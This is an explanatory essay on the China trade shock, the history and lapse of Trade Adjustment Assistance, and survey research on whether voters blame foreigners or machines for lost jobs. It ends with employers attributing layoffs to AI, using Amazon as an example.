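"The China Syndrome", a 2013 paper by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, estimated that Chinese competition explained about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. It also compared a local labour market more exposed to that competition than three quarters of the others with one less exposed than three quarters of them. Between 2000 and 2007 the more exposed market lost an extra 4.5 per cent of its manufacturing workers. Few people moved away. Manufacturing wages did not measurably fall, perhaps because the lowest-paid workers lost their jobs first, but wages in the rest of the local economy fell as people who had lost factory jobs looked for work in shops and services.

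Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014), in *Import Competition and the Great U.S. Employment Sag of the 2000s*, estimated that import competition from China led to a net loss of 2.0 to 2.4 million US jobs between 1999 and 2011. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, found that employment and income per head were still lower in exposed areas in 2019, nine years after the growth in import competition had levelled off. Economists had expected some trouble for factory workers, but in *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (2025), Autor, Dorn and Hanson describe the disruption as far more severe than expected.

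The 2.4 million American jobs lost to Chinese competition over twelve years average 200,000 a year, just under 1 per cent of the 21.2 million layoffs and discharges that American employers made in 2025. The comparison is rough because a net loss of jobs is not a count of layoffs. Still, one of the most damaging economic shocks in recent American history would have been hard to see in the national layoff figures. It did so much damage because it hit the same towns year after year. The 0.7 per cent of layoffs for which employers cited AI in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that AI's harm is small.

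Other economists dispute the totals. Comparing zones shows which did worse than others, but estimating a national loss from that comparison requires assumptions about how the rest of the economy responded. In *US Exports and Employment* (2019), Robert Feenstra, Hong Ma and Yuan Xu found that jobs from growing American exports to the whole world offset most of the losses between 1991 and 2007, leaving a net loss of 300,000 to 400,000. But many of those exports would probably have grown without China, so the offset may not belong in an estimate of the effects of trade with China. Other researchers point to American firms that hired more people because they could buy cheaper Chinese parts, and to lower prices for shoppers. *The China Syndrome* does not measure the price of local services or what families saved on imported goods.

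None of these disputes makes what politicians told workers true. Even if the gains and losses had balanced nationally, a laid-off furniture worker was still out of a job in a town where other employers were also cutting back. The larger estimates don't support the claim that China took all the lost factory jobs either, since on the 2013 estimate about three quarters of the decline up to 2007 had other causes.

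### How Trade Adjustment Assistance worked

Politicians' standing answer for workers who lost jobs to imports was Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a federal programme of retraining and income support that began with the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. President Kennedy wanted authority to cut tariffs and argued that workers hurt by a national policy should not bear its whole cost.

Hardly anyone qualified for the programme at first. A group of workers had to show that a particular tariff cut was the major cause of a rise in imports, and that those imports were the major cause of their layoffs. Rising imports and factory closures usually have several causes, so even a group that had plainly lost out to foreign competition could fail both tests. Union leaders called the programme "burial insurance", and the government approved no workers for it until 1969.

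Under the Trade Act of 1974, imports no longer had to be linked to a tariff cut. They only had to have contributed importantly to the layoffs, and the Department of Labor decided whether they had. A group of three or more workers, or their union, could file a petition, and from 2002 their employer could too. An investigator compared the firm's sales and output with imports, and might ask its customers whether they had switched to foreign suppliers. If the department certified the group, each member could apply for benefits. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* describes the core benefits as paid training, help finding work, and income support during the training. Congress cut the income support in 1981, after layoffs in the car industry had driven up the cost, and later widened eligibility again. The Department of Labor's *TAA Termination Impacts*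 (2024) reports that the programme has served more than 5 million people since 1974.

Federal funding for retraining was always modest. *Why Did Congress Let This Successful Job Retraining Program Expire*, from the Alliance for American Manufacturing, an industry lobby that wanted the program restored, puts it at about $750 million a year. Autor and colleagues calculated what that amounted to in the places imports hit hardest.

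In a hypothetical town of 100,000 people, 65,000 of them of working age, competing Chinese imports rise by $1,000 per worker over a decade, a little over half the average rise in their data. Their estimates imply the following changes there each year.

| | Change per person | Change for the town |
|---|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | −$549 per working-age adult | −$35.7 million |
| All government transfers | +$58 per resident | +$5.8 million |
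| Disability insurance (part of transfers) | +$8.40 per resident | +$840,000 |
| TAA (part of transfers) | +$0.23 per resident | +$23,000 |

For every $100 of lost earnings, government transfers made up about $16, of which TAA supplied about six cents. The TAA estimate is imprecise, because the researchers had only state totals and had to divide them among local areas. But even if the true figure were ten times higher, TAA would supply only 4 per cent of the transfers. Disability insurance paid far more, and most people who start to draw it continue until they retire or die. The country was compensating many of these workers by classing them as unable to work, though it had never decided to do so.

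TAA did help some of the people it reached. The economist Benjamin Hyman compared workers whose petitions went to lenient Department of Labor investigators with similar workers whose petitions went to strict ones. Which investigator a group got was close to chance. Approved workers earned about $50,000 more in total over the following ten years, although the yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. This result applies to borderline cases, where a different investigator might have decided differently. It suggests that retraining was worth paying for but did not permanently restore people to where they would have been. A large evaluation for the department in 2012 found that participants were still earning less after four years than similar people who had claimed unemployment benefit. Hyman's comparison is better, because workers whose whole industry is collapsing may have had worse prospects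 than other unemployed people to begin with.

The Trade Adjustment Assistance programme no longer accepts new workers. In July 2021 it reverted to older rules, which excluded many service workers and people whose employers had moved production to countries without a US trade agreement, such as China. Its authority to certify workers expired on 1 July 2022. By December 2024, 995 petitions covering an estimated 150,058 workers were waiting for an investigation that the law did not allow. Those workers included 956 at Google and 599 at Intuit, a software company, and nobody will establish whether trade, AI or something else cost them their jobs. The Department of Labor shut down its online petition system in May 2025. Its website still lists a fax number for petitions but says the department cannot accept them.

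Representative Linda Sánchez's bill, the *TAA Modernization Act* (2026), would bring the programme back and let a single worker petition. A Senate bill, the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), would instead broadly overhaul unemployment insurance and add "transition wages" for people in retraining.

### Did compensation win votes?

In *Costly Jobs* (2011), the political scientist Yotam Margalit used petitions for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) to locate layoffs that workers attributed to trade. In the 2004 presidential election, local job losses caused by foreign competition cost the incumbent, George W. Bush, more votes than other job losses did. This fits experiments on how people assign blame for offshoring and automation. Between 2000 and 2004, the loss of votes was smaller where the government had certified more of the affected workers for TAA. Compensation seems to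 have reduced the backlash, though certification was not random, and places where petitions succeeded may have differed in other ways.

It's less clear that local trade losses change people's views on trade itself. Ansolabehere and Aviña (2025), in *People not Places*, analysed about 640,000 survey responses from 2006 to 2023 and found that neither a county's exposure to Chinese imports nor its number of TAA petitions meaningfully predicted its residents' views on trade. Party and ideology mattered much more. Lukinovich, Nurullayev and Garand (2020), in *Trade-Induced Job Loss and Support for Free Trade*, did find that state job losses affected attitudes in two surveys from 2016. The larger study deserves more weight because it covers more years and measures exposure more locally. Its results do not overturn Margalit's finding, because a voter can punish a president for a closed factory without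 changing her opinion of tariffs. Frieden (2022), in *Attitudes, Interests, and the Politics of Trade*, thinks researchers still cannot explain how a region's fortunes shape the behaviour of individuals who have lost nothing themselves.

If compensating workers did protect incumbents, politicians made little use of it. In 2016, leading candidates in both parties campaigned against trade agreements. Donald Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods from 2018, and Joe Biden kept most of them. Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) lapse during Biden's presidency. A tariff is a public way for a politician to take a position and blame someone, and shoppers can't easily see its cost on a receipt. A retraining grant reaches a few thousand people, who may never learn who voted for it.

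Congress also had much less reason to fund TAA once neither party was trying to pass large new trade deals. It had historically tied the program to the authority presidents used to negotiate trade agreements, as the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg note in *Trade Adjustment Assistance Regulations Removed*. Supporters of trade deals renewed TAA to win votes for the deals.

### Where AI is different

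When Clinton signed NAFTA, he told those who had feared it that "the gains from this agreement will be your gains, too", and called for the world's best system of worker training (*Remarks on Signing the North American Free Trade Agreement Implementation Act*, 1993). His administration proposed an overhaul of retraining the next year, but Congress did not pass it. The promise of new jobs had included a number and a date, but the expected losses were not broken down by place or occupation. Compensation depended on a later vote, which NAFTA's supporters had less reason to win once the agreement was signed.

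A politician who says that AI will create more jobs than it destroys, and that the government will retrain anyone who loses out, is making the same kind of promise, but there are reasons to expect less from it. Workers hurt by trade had some leverage because each agreement needed a vote, and TAA was part of what supporters offered to win it. No legislature votes on whether an insurer may use software to process its claims forms, so the representatives of workers who lose out have no similar chance to hold out for compensation.

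TAA also covered only job losses with a foreign cause. Under the rules in force until 2021, claims handlers could qualify if their employer moved their work to an office in Manila, but not if it automated the same work in Ohio. Investigators could check a claim about imports by consulting customs records and the firm's customers. Nobody keeps comparable records of work passing from people to machines, so an automation version of TAA that required proof of cause might turn away as many people as the 1962 law did.

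AI may also affect different places than trade did. Chinese imports hit towns that made furniture, clothing or toys, where a factory closure was visible and hurt nearby shops. The office jobs most exposed to AI are scattered across cities with many other employers. That could make the damage easier to absorb, but it would also make it harder for researchers to detect by comparing places.

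## Why are foreigners blamed for lost jobs more readily than machines?

In 2016 leading candidates in both American parties attacked trade agreements but said little about machines. According to Nicole Wu's *Misattributed blame* (2022), Hillary Clinton was the only major presidential candidate to acknowledge the challenge of automation, and her campaign website mentioned it six times during the election. Voters seldom raised it either. That year's American National Election Studies survey asked an open question about the country's most important problem, and three of the 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology.

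Donald Trump's tweets show the same imbalance. *Why Populists Neglect Automation* (Chaudoin and Mangini, 2021) counted 29 by April 2020 that contained "automation", "robot" or "technology", and at least 528 that contained "trade" or "tariff". Not all of these tweets assigned blame for lost jobs, since one about technology might praise it and one about trade might have nothing to do with jobs. Still, a gap of 18 to one is too wide for such tweets to explain.

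Blaming foreigners more than machines is puzzling only if machines eliminated more jobs, and the evidence for that is weaker than people often suggest. Wu points out that American factories nearly doubled their output between 1987 and 2018 while cutting employment by 30 per cent. Machines could explain this pattern, but so could imports, by closing the least productive factories and leaving the best ones open. Chinese competition explains only about a quarter of the fall in factory jobs up to 2007, but machines did not necessarily cause the rest, because recessions and changes in what people buy also close factories.

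### Do workers blame the wrong cause?

Wu proposes that workers who feel threatened by machines mistakenly blame foreigners and turn against them. To test this, she used the 2016 election survey, in which people described their jobs in their own words. She matched 2,652 of the descriptions to official occupations and gave each occupation a score from 0 to 1 for how easily computers could take it over. The scores came from a 2017 study whose researchers judged 70 occupations by hand and used an algorithm to estimate the rest. Wu compared these scores with people's views on trade, immigration and offshoring (moving work to other countries).

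Workers in more automatable jobs were more hostile to immigration and to trade agreements. Wu allowed for age, education, income, party, nationalism, attitudes to other ethnic groups, and the threat to each person's job from imports and offshoring. The odds of giving a more restrictive answer on immigration were still about 1.6 times as high for workers whose jobs scored 1 for automatability as for those whose jobs scored 0. The odds of opposing trade agreements were about 1.4 times as high. These controls roughly halved the estimates, so much of the raw link came from differences in who holds automatable jobs. She found no clear link with views on offshoring, perhaps because 70 per cent of respondents already wanted the government to discourage it.

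The same workers might also be losing out to foreign competition, so Wu repeated the analysis for people whose work cannot be imported, such as teachers, firefighters and waiters. The links to trade and immigration were about as strong as before, and a link to offshoring appeared. This is her best evidence that hostility to trade can have causes other than trade. It is less useful for immigration, because a waiter can lose a job to an immigrant.

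None of this shows that anyone blamed foreigners for what a machine did. The survey had no question about what threatened people's jobs, and the automation scores are experts' judgments, which the workers may not have known or believed. Some unmeasured difference, such as living in a declining town, could also explain the correlation by both putting people in automatable jobs and turning them against trade. And a worker who knows that software is about to eliminate half the jobs in her occupation could reasonably want fewer immigrants, because she has more reason to worry about competition for the jobs that remain.

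Wu gives several reasons why machines escape blame. People like them, and few would give up cash machines to save bank tellers' jobs. In a 2011 survey, only 6.9 per cent of Americans thought that more emphasis on technology would be bad. People also tend to think their own jobs are safe. Two thirds of Americans told the Pew Research Center in 2016 that machines would do much of today's human work within fifty years, but four fifths expected their own jobs to survive. And a factory that moves abroad leaves an empty building that can be filmed, while a firm that automates may keep the same building open with fewer workers.

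Mutz (2021), in *(Mis)Attributing the Causes of American Job Loss*, reports two experiments, one on a nationally representative sample, that varied whether people heard factory job losses attributed to trade or to automation. The attribution affected how much people supported international trade, how strongly they reacted emotionally to the losses, and whether they believed tariffs could bring the jobs back. Even a single job lost to trade heightened white Americans' sense of national superiority. Mutz also found that public discussion in 2018 attributed the losses mainly to trade. If that overstated trade's role, as research on Chinese imports suggests, it probably made Americans more protectionist than an accurate account would have.

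### The same layoffs with different causes

The economist James Ingram told a story about an entrepreneur who opens a factory so advanced that it hardly needs workers. The public admires him until a journalist discovers that he has been making the goods abroad and importing them. People then condemn him for destroying American jobs, although the goods are just as cheap and the same people are out of work.

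Rodrik and Di Tella (2019), in *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, tested whether people react this way. In the summer of 2018 they recruited Americans online and kept 5,685 after removing those who had rushed or admitted to not paying attention. Most read an invented news story about a garment plant closing with the loss of 900 jobs. The researchers randomly varied the reason for the closure, which was new technology, falling demand, bad management, or a move of production to France or Cambodia. A comparison group read about the same plant with no closure. Everyone then chose whether the government should do nothing, help the workers financially, or restrict imports.

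In the comparison group, 9 per cent chose import limits and 70 per cent chose financial help. The share choosing import limits rose to 13 per cent when the plant closed for a reason unrelated to trade, to 23 per cent when the work went to France and to 29 per cent when it went to Cambodia. The France and Cambodia stories differed only in the name of the country, which accounts for the six-point gap between them. Some versions of the Cambodian story also mentioned child labour and unsafe conditions, but this made no overall difference. *The political economy of reshoring* found a smaller gap of the same kind in an experiment, where 64 per cent of Americans supported bringing production back from China and 60 per cent from Canada.

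These respondents knew from the story why the plant had closed, so a mistake about the cause cannot explain why offshoring provoked more of them than technology did. Support for import limits rose even when technology was the only cause given, which looks like a mistake because a tariff would do nothing about machines. But the survey offered no option for restricting technology, so respondents who wanted that may have picked the tariff as the closest choice.

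Bad management was the only cause that clearly raised support for helping the workers, and it hardly affected support for import limits. Rodrik and Di Tella argue that this is because a tariff also helps the employer, and people did not want to reward the managers who had caused the closure. Respondents seem to have cared about who deserved help as well as how many people lost their jobs.

In *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects*, Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc studied preferences for leaders instead of policies. In the winter of 2021–22, they asked 3,505 Americans to imagine that a local company was laying off 1,000 people because it was moving production abroad, replacing workers with new technology or going bankrupt. Respondents then rated, from 0 to 10, how well different kinds of politician would prevent such layoffs. Their measure of support for authoritarian leaders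 combined the ratings for a politician who accepts that force is sometimes necessary, one who does not feel constrained by rules, and one who does whatever it takes for local people even if it upsets others.

Leaders who break rules received an average rating of about 5.0 after the bankruptcy story. Offshoring raised that rating by 0.21 points, and automation raised it by 0.04, which is too little to distinguish from zero. People were also more likely to say that political leaders should prevent the layoffs after either of these stories than after the bankruptcy story, though the effect of offshoring was about twice as large. This suggests that people saw automation as a matter for politicians, even though it did not clearly increase their support for those who break rules.

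A fifth of a point on a ten-point scale is a small shift in opinion. McGill University's announcement, *Only some kinds of job losses cause voters to elect strong leaders* (2026), overstates the result, because nobody voted in the experiment. The effect might be larger among people who lose their own jobs or hear the message for years, but the experiment cannot show that.

Baccini and colleagues think the difference comes from group identity. Offshoring benefits foreign workers, whom voters can see as rivals, while no group gains as visibly from automation. White Americans, as the historically dominant group, should then be the most likely to feel that their side is losing. In support, the researchers found that offshoring had a stronger effect on people who guessed that most of the 1,000 laid-off workers would be white. But white respondents' guesses were skewed almost as much for automation.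 Allowing for other characteristics, their guesses for the number of non-white workers laid off were 56 lower than other respondents' for offshoring and 50 lower for automation. The guesses were also not randomly assigned, so they may reflect political views people already held.

### How news coverage moves the blame

Outside experiments, people usually learn the cause of a layoff from news reports, which repeat explanations from people with interests to protect. In late 2018 General Motors announced that it would close five plants in the United States and Canada. Its chief executive cited changing market conditions. Trump blamed the company, union leaders said it was putting profits before families, and Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio blamed Trump for failing to negotiate a strong enough replacement for NAFTA. The closures were expected to eliminate 3,805 American jobs, in a quarter when private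 employers eliminated 6.9 million.

In the summer of 2020, Brutger and Guisinger's *Framing Layoffs* study showed almost 6,000 Americans and Canadians different explanations for the General Motors closures. The explanations readily shifted blame from the company to the government. They also changed people's support for trade policies, but not for unemployment benefits or retraining. A company that gets its own explanation of a closure into the news may therefore escape some of the blame. A politician who talks about trade can change opinion on tariffs more easily than on help for the workers.

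In a sample of press coverage of the closures, Brutger and Guisinger (2021) found that 54 per cent of the items mentioned market forces as a cause and 27 per cent mentioned the government. But about 32 per cent of the headlines named a politician and only 6 per cent referred to market forces, so someone who read only the headlines would have learned more about the political dispute than about what caused the closures.

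### Why a nationalist might spare the machines

Chaudoin and Mangini argue that many voters have a consistent reason to resist imports but not machines, and are not simply confused. These voters, whom they call economic nationalists, want their country to make as much as possible for itself. Imports take jobs and also make the country depend on foreigners. American-made machines take jobs too, but they strengthen an industry in which the United States leads and exports. An economic nationalist can therefore support a tariff without hesitation but will be torn over a limit on automation. Politicians can keep these voters united by attacking imports, but would divide them by attacking robots.

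In their model, a voter chooses how much to rely on each of two responses to a shock that makes the country richer but hurts some people. The government can weaken the shock with a tariff on imports or a regulation that slows automation, or it can let the shock happen, tax the winners and pay the losers. The two responses are substitutes, since the more jobs a tariff protects, the fewer people need payments.

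In one numerical illustration of the trade-off, winners and losers each start with an income of 10, and the shock adds 10 to the total. Winners gain 12.5 and losers lose 2.5, leaving them with 22.5 and 7.5. A tariff or regulation of strength *p* shrinks the total gain to 10 − *p*². A payment of *t* from the winners gives the losers only ln(1 + *t*), because taxing and paying people wastes some of the money, and larger payments waste more.

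With *p* = 1, the total gain falls from 10 to 9. The winners lose 1.25 and the losers get back 0.25, so the winners lose five units for each unit the losers gain. A payment that helps the losers by the same 0.25 costs the winners only about 0.28. Payments become more wasteful as they grow, but they remain cheaper than tariffs or regulation until *t* reaches 4, which lifts the losers to about 9.1. A voter who cares only about people's incomes would therefore use only payments up to that point, and add tariffs or regulation only to help the losers further.

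An economic nationalist also cares where goods are made. When imports displace workers, she values a tariff partly for its own sake, so she wants a higher one than its economic effects justify and smaller payments to the workers. When American automation displaces them, she wants less regulation and larger payments, because regulation weakens an industry she is proud of. This would explain why politicians attack trade and why they rarely offer the workers generous help as well.

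Chaudoin and Mangini tested the prediction in the autumn of 2020 on 3,154 Americans. Each read one of four randomly assigned versions of an invented news article about layoffs at a General Motors plant in Michigan. In the article, the company moved the jobs abroad, moved them to another American state, replaced the workers with American technology, or replaced them with European and Asian technology. Respondents then rated their agreement, from 0 to 100, with raising unemployment benefits, restricting car imports and limiting automation.

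The theory makes predictions about how people divide their support among these policies, so the researchers calculated each policy's share of a respondent's total agreement. Their estimates imply these average shares for people who took the survey in October:

| Cause of the layoffs | Limit automation | Restrict imports | Raise unemployment benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| American technology | 28.2% | 32.3% | 39.5% |
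| Foreign technology | 30.5% | 32.0% | 37.4% |
| Jobs moved to another state | 29.4% | 32.8% | 37.7% |
| Jobs moved abroad | 29.8% | 33.8% | 36.4% |

The comparison between American and foreign technology supports the theory best. The workers lost their jobs to machines in both cases, but when the machines were foreign, the share of people who favored limiting automation was 2.3 percentage points higher and the share who favored benefits was 2.1 points lower. If people simply failed to notice automation, they would have had no reason to care who built the machines.

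The evidence on relocation is weaker. The theory predicts that people will favour tariffs much more when jobs go to another country than when they go to another state, but the share for import limits rose by only one point, which was not statistically significant. Moving jobs abroad mostly raised combined agreement with all three policies, by about 10 points out of 300. Chaudoin and Mangini suggest that respondents saw the move abroad as a bigger shock, which may have hidden a shift between policies. The main comparisons also did not separate nationalists from other people, although the theory is about nationalists.

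At the end of the survey, only 63 per cent of respondents correctly picked the main cause of the layoffs from a list of four, although they had read the article minutes earlier. Chaudoin and Mangini argue that ignorance cannot explain their results because they gave people clear information, but more than a third of the sample had missed or forgotten it. That probably made the measured effects smaller. It also suggests that many people who see a news report about a real layoff do not take in the reason for it.

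### Are voters mistaken, or do they care about something else?

If Wu is right, many voters would turn to better remedies once they knew what threatened their jobs. But voters who knew the cause could still want tariffs if, as Chaudoin and Mangini argue, they care about where goods are made as well as who has work. The two explanations could apply to different people, or even to the same person.

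Mistakes about the cause cannot fully explain why people blame foreigners more readily than machines. In experiments where researchers tell people why jobs disappeared, they still react more strongly to a foreign cause. But workers in real life may never hear that explanation, so the experiments do not show that voters usually know the cause. Mutz found that public discussion blamed the losses mainly on trade, which is a reason to doubt that they do.

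Researchers could test this directly by asking people who had lost their jobs what they blamed and comparing the answers with their employers' records. If most of those who had lost work to machines blamed imports or immigrants, they would be wrong about the cause. If they blamed machines and still wanted tariffs, their support for tariffs would have some other explanation. Trade Adjustment Assistance files could supply the records for jobs lost to imports, but not for jobs lost to automation.

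Researchers could also correct people's beliefs and see whether their policy views change. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reported that in Baobao Zhang's experiments, information about automation did not change views on trade and immigration. Alfaro (2023) and her co-authors found that telling Americans about the benefits of trade made them, especially Republicans, choose more protectionist policies. These results count against the idea that correct information is enough. People may have rejected what they read, however, so the results do not show that the original beliefs were harmless. A better test would first check whether respondents believed the information, then whether those who did changed their minds about policy.

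Comparing countries would also help. Chaudoin and Mangini's model predicts that voters in a country that imports most of its machines should be more willing to restrict them, since a limit would not hurt a domestic industry. If voters everywhere overlook machines because they are hard to see or well liked, where the machines come from should matter much less.

Party loyalty may be a better explanation than mistakes or nationalism. Guisinger (2021), in *Trade Policy is Back in the News*, argues that people's views on trade now follow from their party instead of determining which party they support. Consistent with this, Pew surveys found that Republicans and Democrats had similar, strongly positive views of free trade agreements in 2014, but by 2017–18 more than two thirds of Democrats and barely a third of Republicans were positive. Factories and robots did not change enough in three or four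 years to explain that split. In Rodrik and Di Tella's experiment, stories about offshoring raised support for import limits by 33 points among Trump's supporters and by 9 points among Hillary Clinton's.

Politicians have practical reasons to blame foreigners rather than machines. A government can raise tariffs or deport people quickly, often without a new law, and then announce how much it collected or how many people left. Limits on automation are harder to design, and politicians would have to persuade voters that greater efficiency is bad. These advantages exist even if voters understand why jobs were lost. But tariffs are a poor remedy for jobs lost to machines. Politicians can honestly say they support tariffs because voters want the country to make more of its own goods, as long as they don't also promise voters their old jobs back.

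### Does AI break the pattern?

There is good reason to expect people to blame AI more directly than they blamed factory robots. The companies that make leading AI systems are famous and their chief executives are often in the news, whereas few voters could name a maker of industrial robots. AI also threatens office workers, who tend to be better educated than factory workers. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) note in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* that these workers often hold more liberal cultural views, so blaming foreigners may work less well for politicians seeking their support.

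The fame of American AI companies could move public opinion either way. On Chaudoin and Mangini's account, it should protect the companies, because economic nationalists will hesitate to weaken an industry that the United States leads. But fame also gives angry workers someone to blame. Rodrik and Di Tella found that people who could blame bad managers wanted to help the workers instead of protecting the firm. Voters may react similarly if they come to see AI layoffs as choices by particular executives.

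The best direct comparison so far comes from Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*. They gave about 6,000 Americans and Canadians descriptions of changes that affected both jobs and prices. Some people saw changes caused by generative AI, and others saw changes caused by offshoring. Respondents preferred AI to offshoring, Democrats most clearly. They also cared about prices at least as much as jobs. A firm that uses AI to make its products cheaper may therefore face less opposition than its layoffs alone would suggest.

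In *The Coming AI Backlash* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), the same team described the survey. Each respondent read four of 81 scenarios. In one, AI halved the price of smartphones, eliminated a quarter of factory jobs and increased data science jobs by a quarter. Respondents then rated possible policies from 1 to 5. They rated retraining highest, at about 4, followed by regulation of the technology and then social spending. Limits on immigration averaged 3.4 and limits on trade 3.2. Republicans rated immigration limits highest, at 4.0, and gave trade limits 3.5.

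The survey only partly supports the conclusion that people who fear losing their jobs to AI want to shut out foreigners. A score of 3.2 is barely above the middle of the scale, and people could support every policy on the list. The averages also include respondents who had no particular fear of AI, and some of the scenarios were about offshoring.

Borwein and colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians in November 2023 what would happen if a company adopted AI. They sorted respondents into four groups by their answers and looked at the worried group separately. That group, the largest at 37.5 per cent, expected AI to replace workers, push down wages and hiring, and benefit only the companies. Another 33.5 per cent expected it to make workers better at their jobs. The rest either did not know or thought AI would make little difference.

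Respondents could choose up to three of ten policies. Regulating AI and retraining workers were the most popular choices overall. People who expected AI to replace workers were more likely than the optimists to choose taxing or regulating AI and to want less immigration, especially of low-skilled workers, but less likely to want limits on trade. Because each person had only three choices, some people may have chosen a tax on AI in place of tariffs. Even so, the old pattern seems to hold only partly for AI, since the people who feared the technology were willing to restrict it directly. Immigration remained a target, although restricting it could encourage firms to use more AI if it makes labour scarcer and more expensive.

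The Foreign Affairs article describes a later experiment in which Wu told Americans that robots threatened jobs. Republicans became much more hostile to immigrants, Democrats turned against trade, and almost nobody wanted to slow the technology down. This is stronger evidence than the correlation she found earlier, because she introduced the threat herself. It conflicts with Zhang's finding that such information has no effect. This may be because the two parties move against different targets, so averaging across all voters makes the change look smaller.

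Most of this research is too old to settle how voters will react to AI. The surveys on generative AI date from November 2023, before employers had attributed large numbers of layoffs to it, and many respondents were guessing about a technology they had barely used. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, McGuire describes AI as deeply unpopular but notes that it is absent from Gallup's latest list of the issues that matter most to American voters. Opposition to AI has therefore not yet become a settled party position the way opposition to trade did after 2016. If Guisinger is right that voters take their views on trade from their parties, the politicians who first make AI layoffs a major issue will have considerable influence over whom voters blame.

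The nationality of AI companies could matter more as foreign AI improves. In Chaudoin and Mangini's experiment, the foreign version of the automation story included a picture of the headquarters of Alibaba, a Chinese technology company. Readers of that version put more weight on limiting automation in general. So a politician who wanted to restrict AI might gain more support by talking about Chinese systems, even if American ones had replaced most of the workers.

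## Why do employers say AI caused their layoffs?

An employer usually has several reasons for a round of layoffs and can choose which one to announce. The experiments on blame suggest why an employer that is moving work abroad or has hired too many people is tempted to blame AI instead. People reacted more strongly to offshoring than to machines, and they seemed unwilling to reward bad managers.

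### What each audience hears

Suppose the insurer with 1,000 claims handlers hired 200 too many during a boom and now dismisses them. If its chief executive admits this, shareholders learn that she misjudged demand at their expense. If she says that software lets the company settle the same claims with 800 people, the dismissals look like good management. Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab argued in Fortune (2026) that blaming AI also spares chief executives from telling investors that they have struggled with tariffs, falling immigration and unpredictable policy.

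Jason Schloetzer, who teaches at Georgetown University's business school, told Quartz that executives find it easier to blame layoffs on technological change than on incompetent leadership. But this explanation is less convincing to staff, who tend to know how much AI their employer uses. In remarks summarised by his firm, Bracewell (2026), the lawyer David Shargel warned that employees may stop trusting the company if they have never seen software do their departed colleagues' work.

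Firms that sell AI can also use their own layoffs to show customers what the product can do. Salesforce, which sells AI agents for customer service, cut 4,000 of its own support jobs in September 2025. A bank or an airline has reason to avoid mentioning AI, because its customers may not want to deal with a chatbot. Employers also have to consider officials and unions. A firm that names AI may face demands for consultation, and New York now asks about automation on the form that larger employers file before mass layoffs.

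### Oxford Economics' productivity test

Oxford Economics makes the best-known sceptical argument in *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026). The forecasting firm concluded in January that companies did not appear to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale. It suspected that some were trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story" when they had hired too many people or were facing weak demand.

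Part of Oxford Economics' evidence was that employers seldom mentioned AI. *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in the first eleven months of 2025 employers blamed market and economic conditions for about 245,000 job cuts, more than four times as many as they blamed on AI. But by July 2026 AI had been the most commonly cited reason for five months in a row, according to a Financial Times article in The Irish Times. In November economic conditions were ahead again, but by only five percentage points. This change doesn't refute Oxford Economics, because an increase in AI washing would produce the same figures.

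Oxford Economics also used productivity as evidence. Growth in output per worker should speed up if software is replacing people on a large scale, and in January the firm found that it generally had not. American productivity growth was still unremarkable in the third quarter of 2026, so the test gives the same result.

The November jobs report could be an early sign of change. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, but unemployment fell to 4 per cent, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). If output keeps growing while payrolls shrink, productivity will jump. One month of payroll figures can't establish that this is happening, but Oxford Economics warned that the picture could change quickly.

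The test can detect mass replacement but can't show whether a particular employer is telling the truth. Suppose AI really caused all 142,393 cuts for which employers cited it between January and November 2026, and software took over all the work. On payrolls of about 160 million, output per worker would rise by about 0.09 per cent, far too little to notice in national figures. Productivity growth would look much the same if all those employers were AI washing. The company's own statements are a better starting point for judging a single layoff.

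### Amazon, Block and ASML

In June 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that efficiency gains from AI would probably "reduce our total corporate workforce" over the next few years. He also said that some kinds of job would grow and that it was hard to know where the total would end up. That October Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts. Beth Galetti, its head of human resources, explained them mainly as a way to remove layers of management and bureaucracy. She gave AI as part of the reason a company that was doing well would cut jobs, saying it let companies innovate so fast that Amazon had to be leaner.

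Later that week Jassy told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least", and not really financially driven either. He attributed them to culture (Fortune, 2025). In January, when the company cut about 16,000 more jobs, Galetti's message (Amazon, 2026) again cited layers and bureaucracy and did not mention AI.

Smaller rounds followed. In October 2026 the company cut hundreds of jobs in its retail business, including some in customer service (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit*). In December it cut fewer than 1,000 jobs across Kindle, books, human resources and its business-supplies unit (Betz, 2026, *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units*). The company again denied that AI was the reason (Grace L., 2026, *Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame*).

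Scott Dylan, who runs an AI investment fund, told Quartz that Jassy had linked the cuts to AI and then backed away from that claim. That is a little unfair, because Jassy's June message was a forecast, and neither he nor Galetti said that software was already doing the work of the people who left. But Amazon did change its emphasis with the audience. It told staff about AI as part of the background to the cuts and, surprisingly, told investors that AI was not the cause.

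Jassy's claim that the cuts were not financially driven is harder to accept. Amazon expected to spend more than $200 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, about 60 per cent more than in 2025, and was looking for savings wherever it could, according to *'AI-washing' and 'forever layoffs'* (Zillman, 2026). The layoffs would have paid for only a small part of that spending. If each of the 30,000 jobs cost $200,000 a year, an invented but plausible figure, cutting them would save $6 billion, or about 3 per cent of the planned total.

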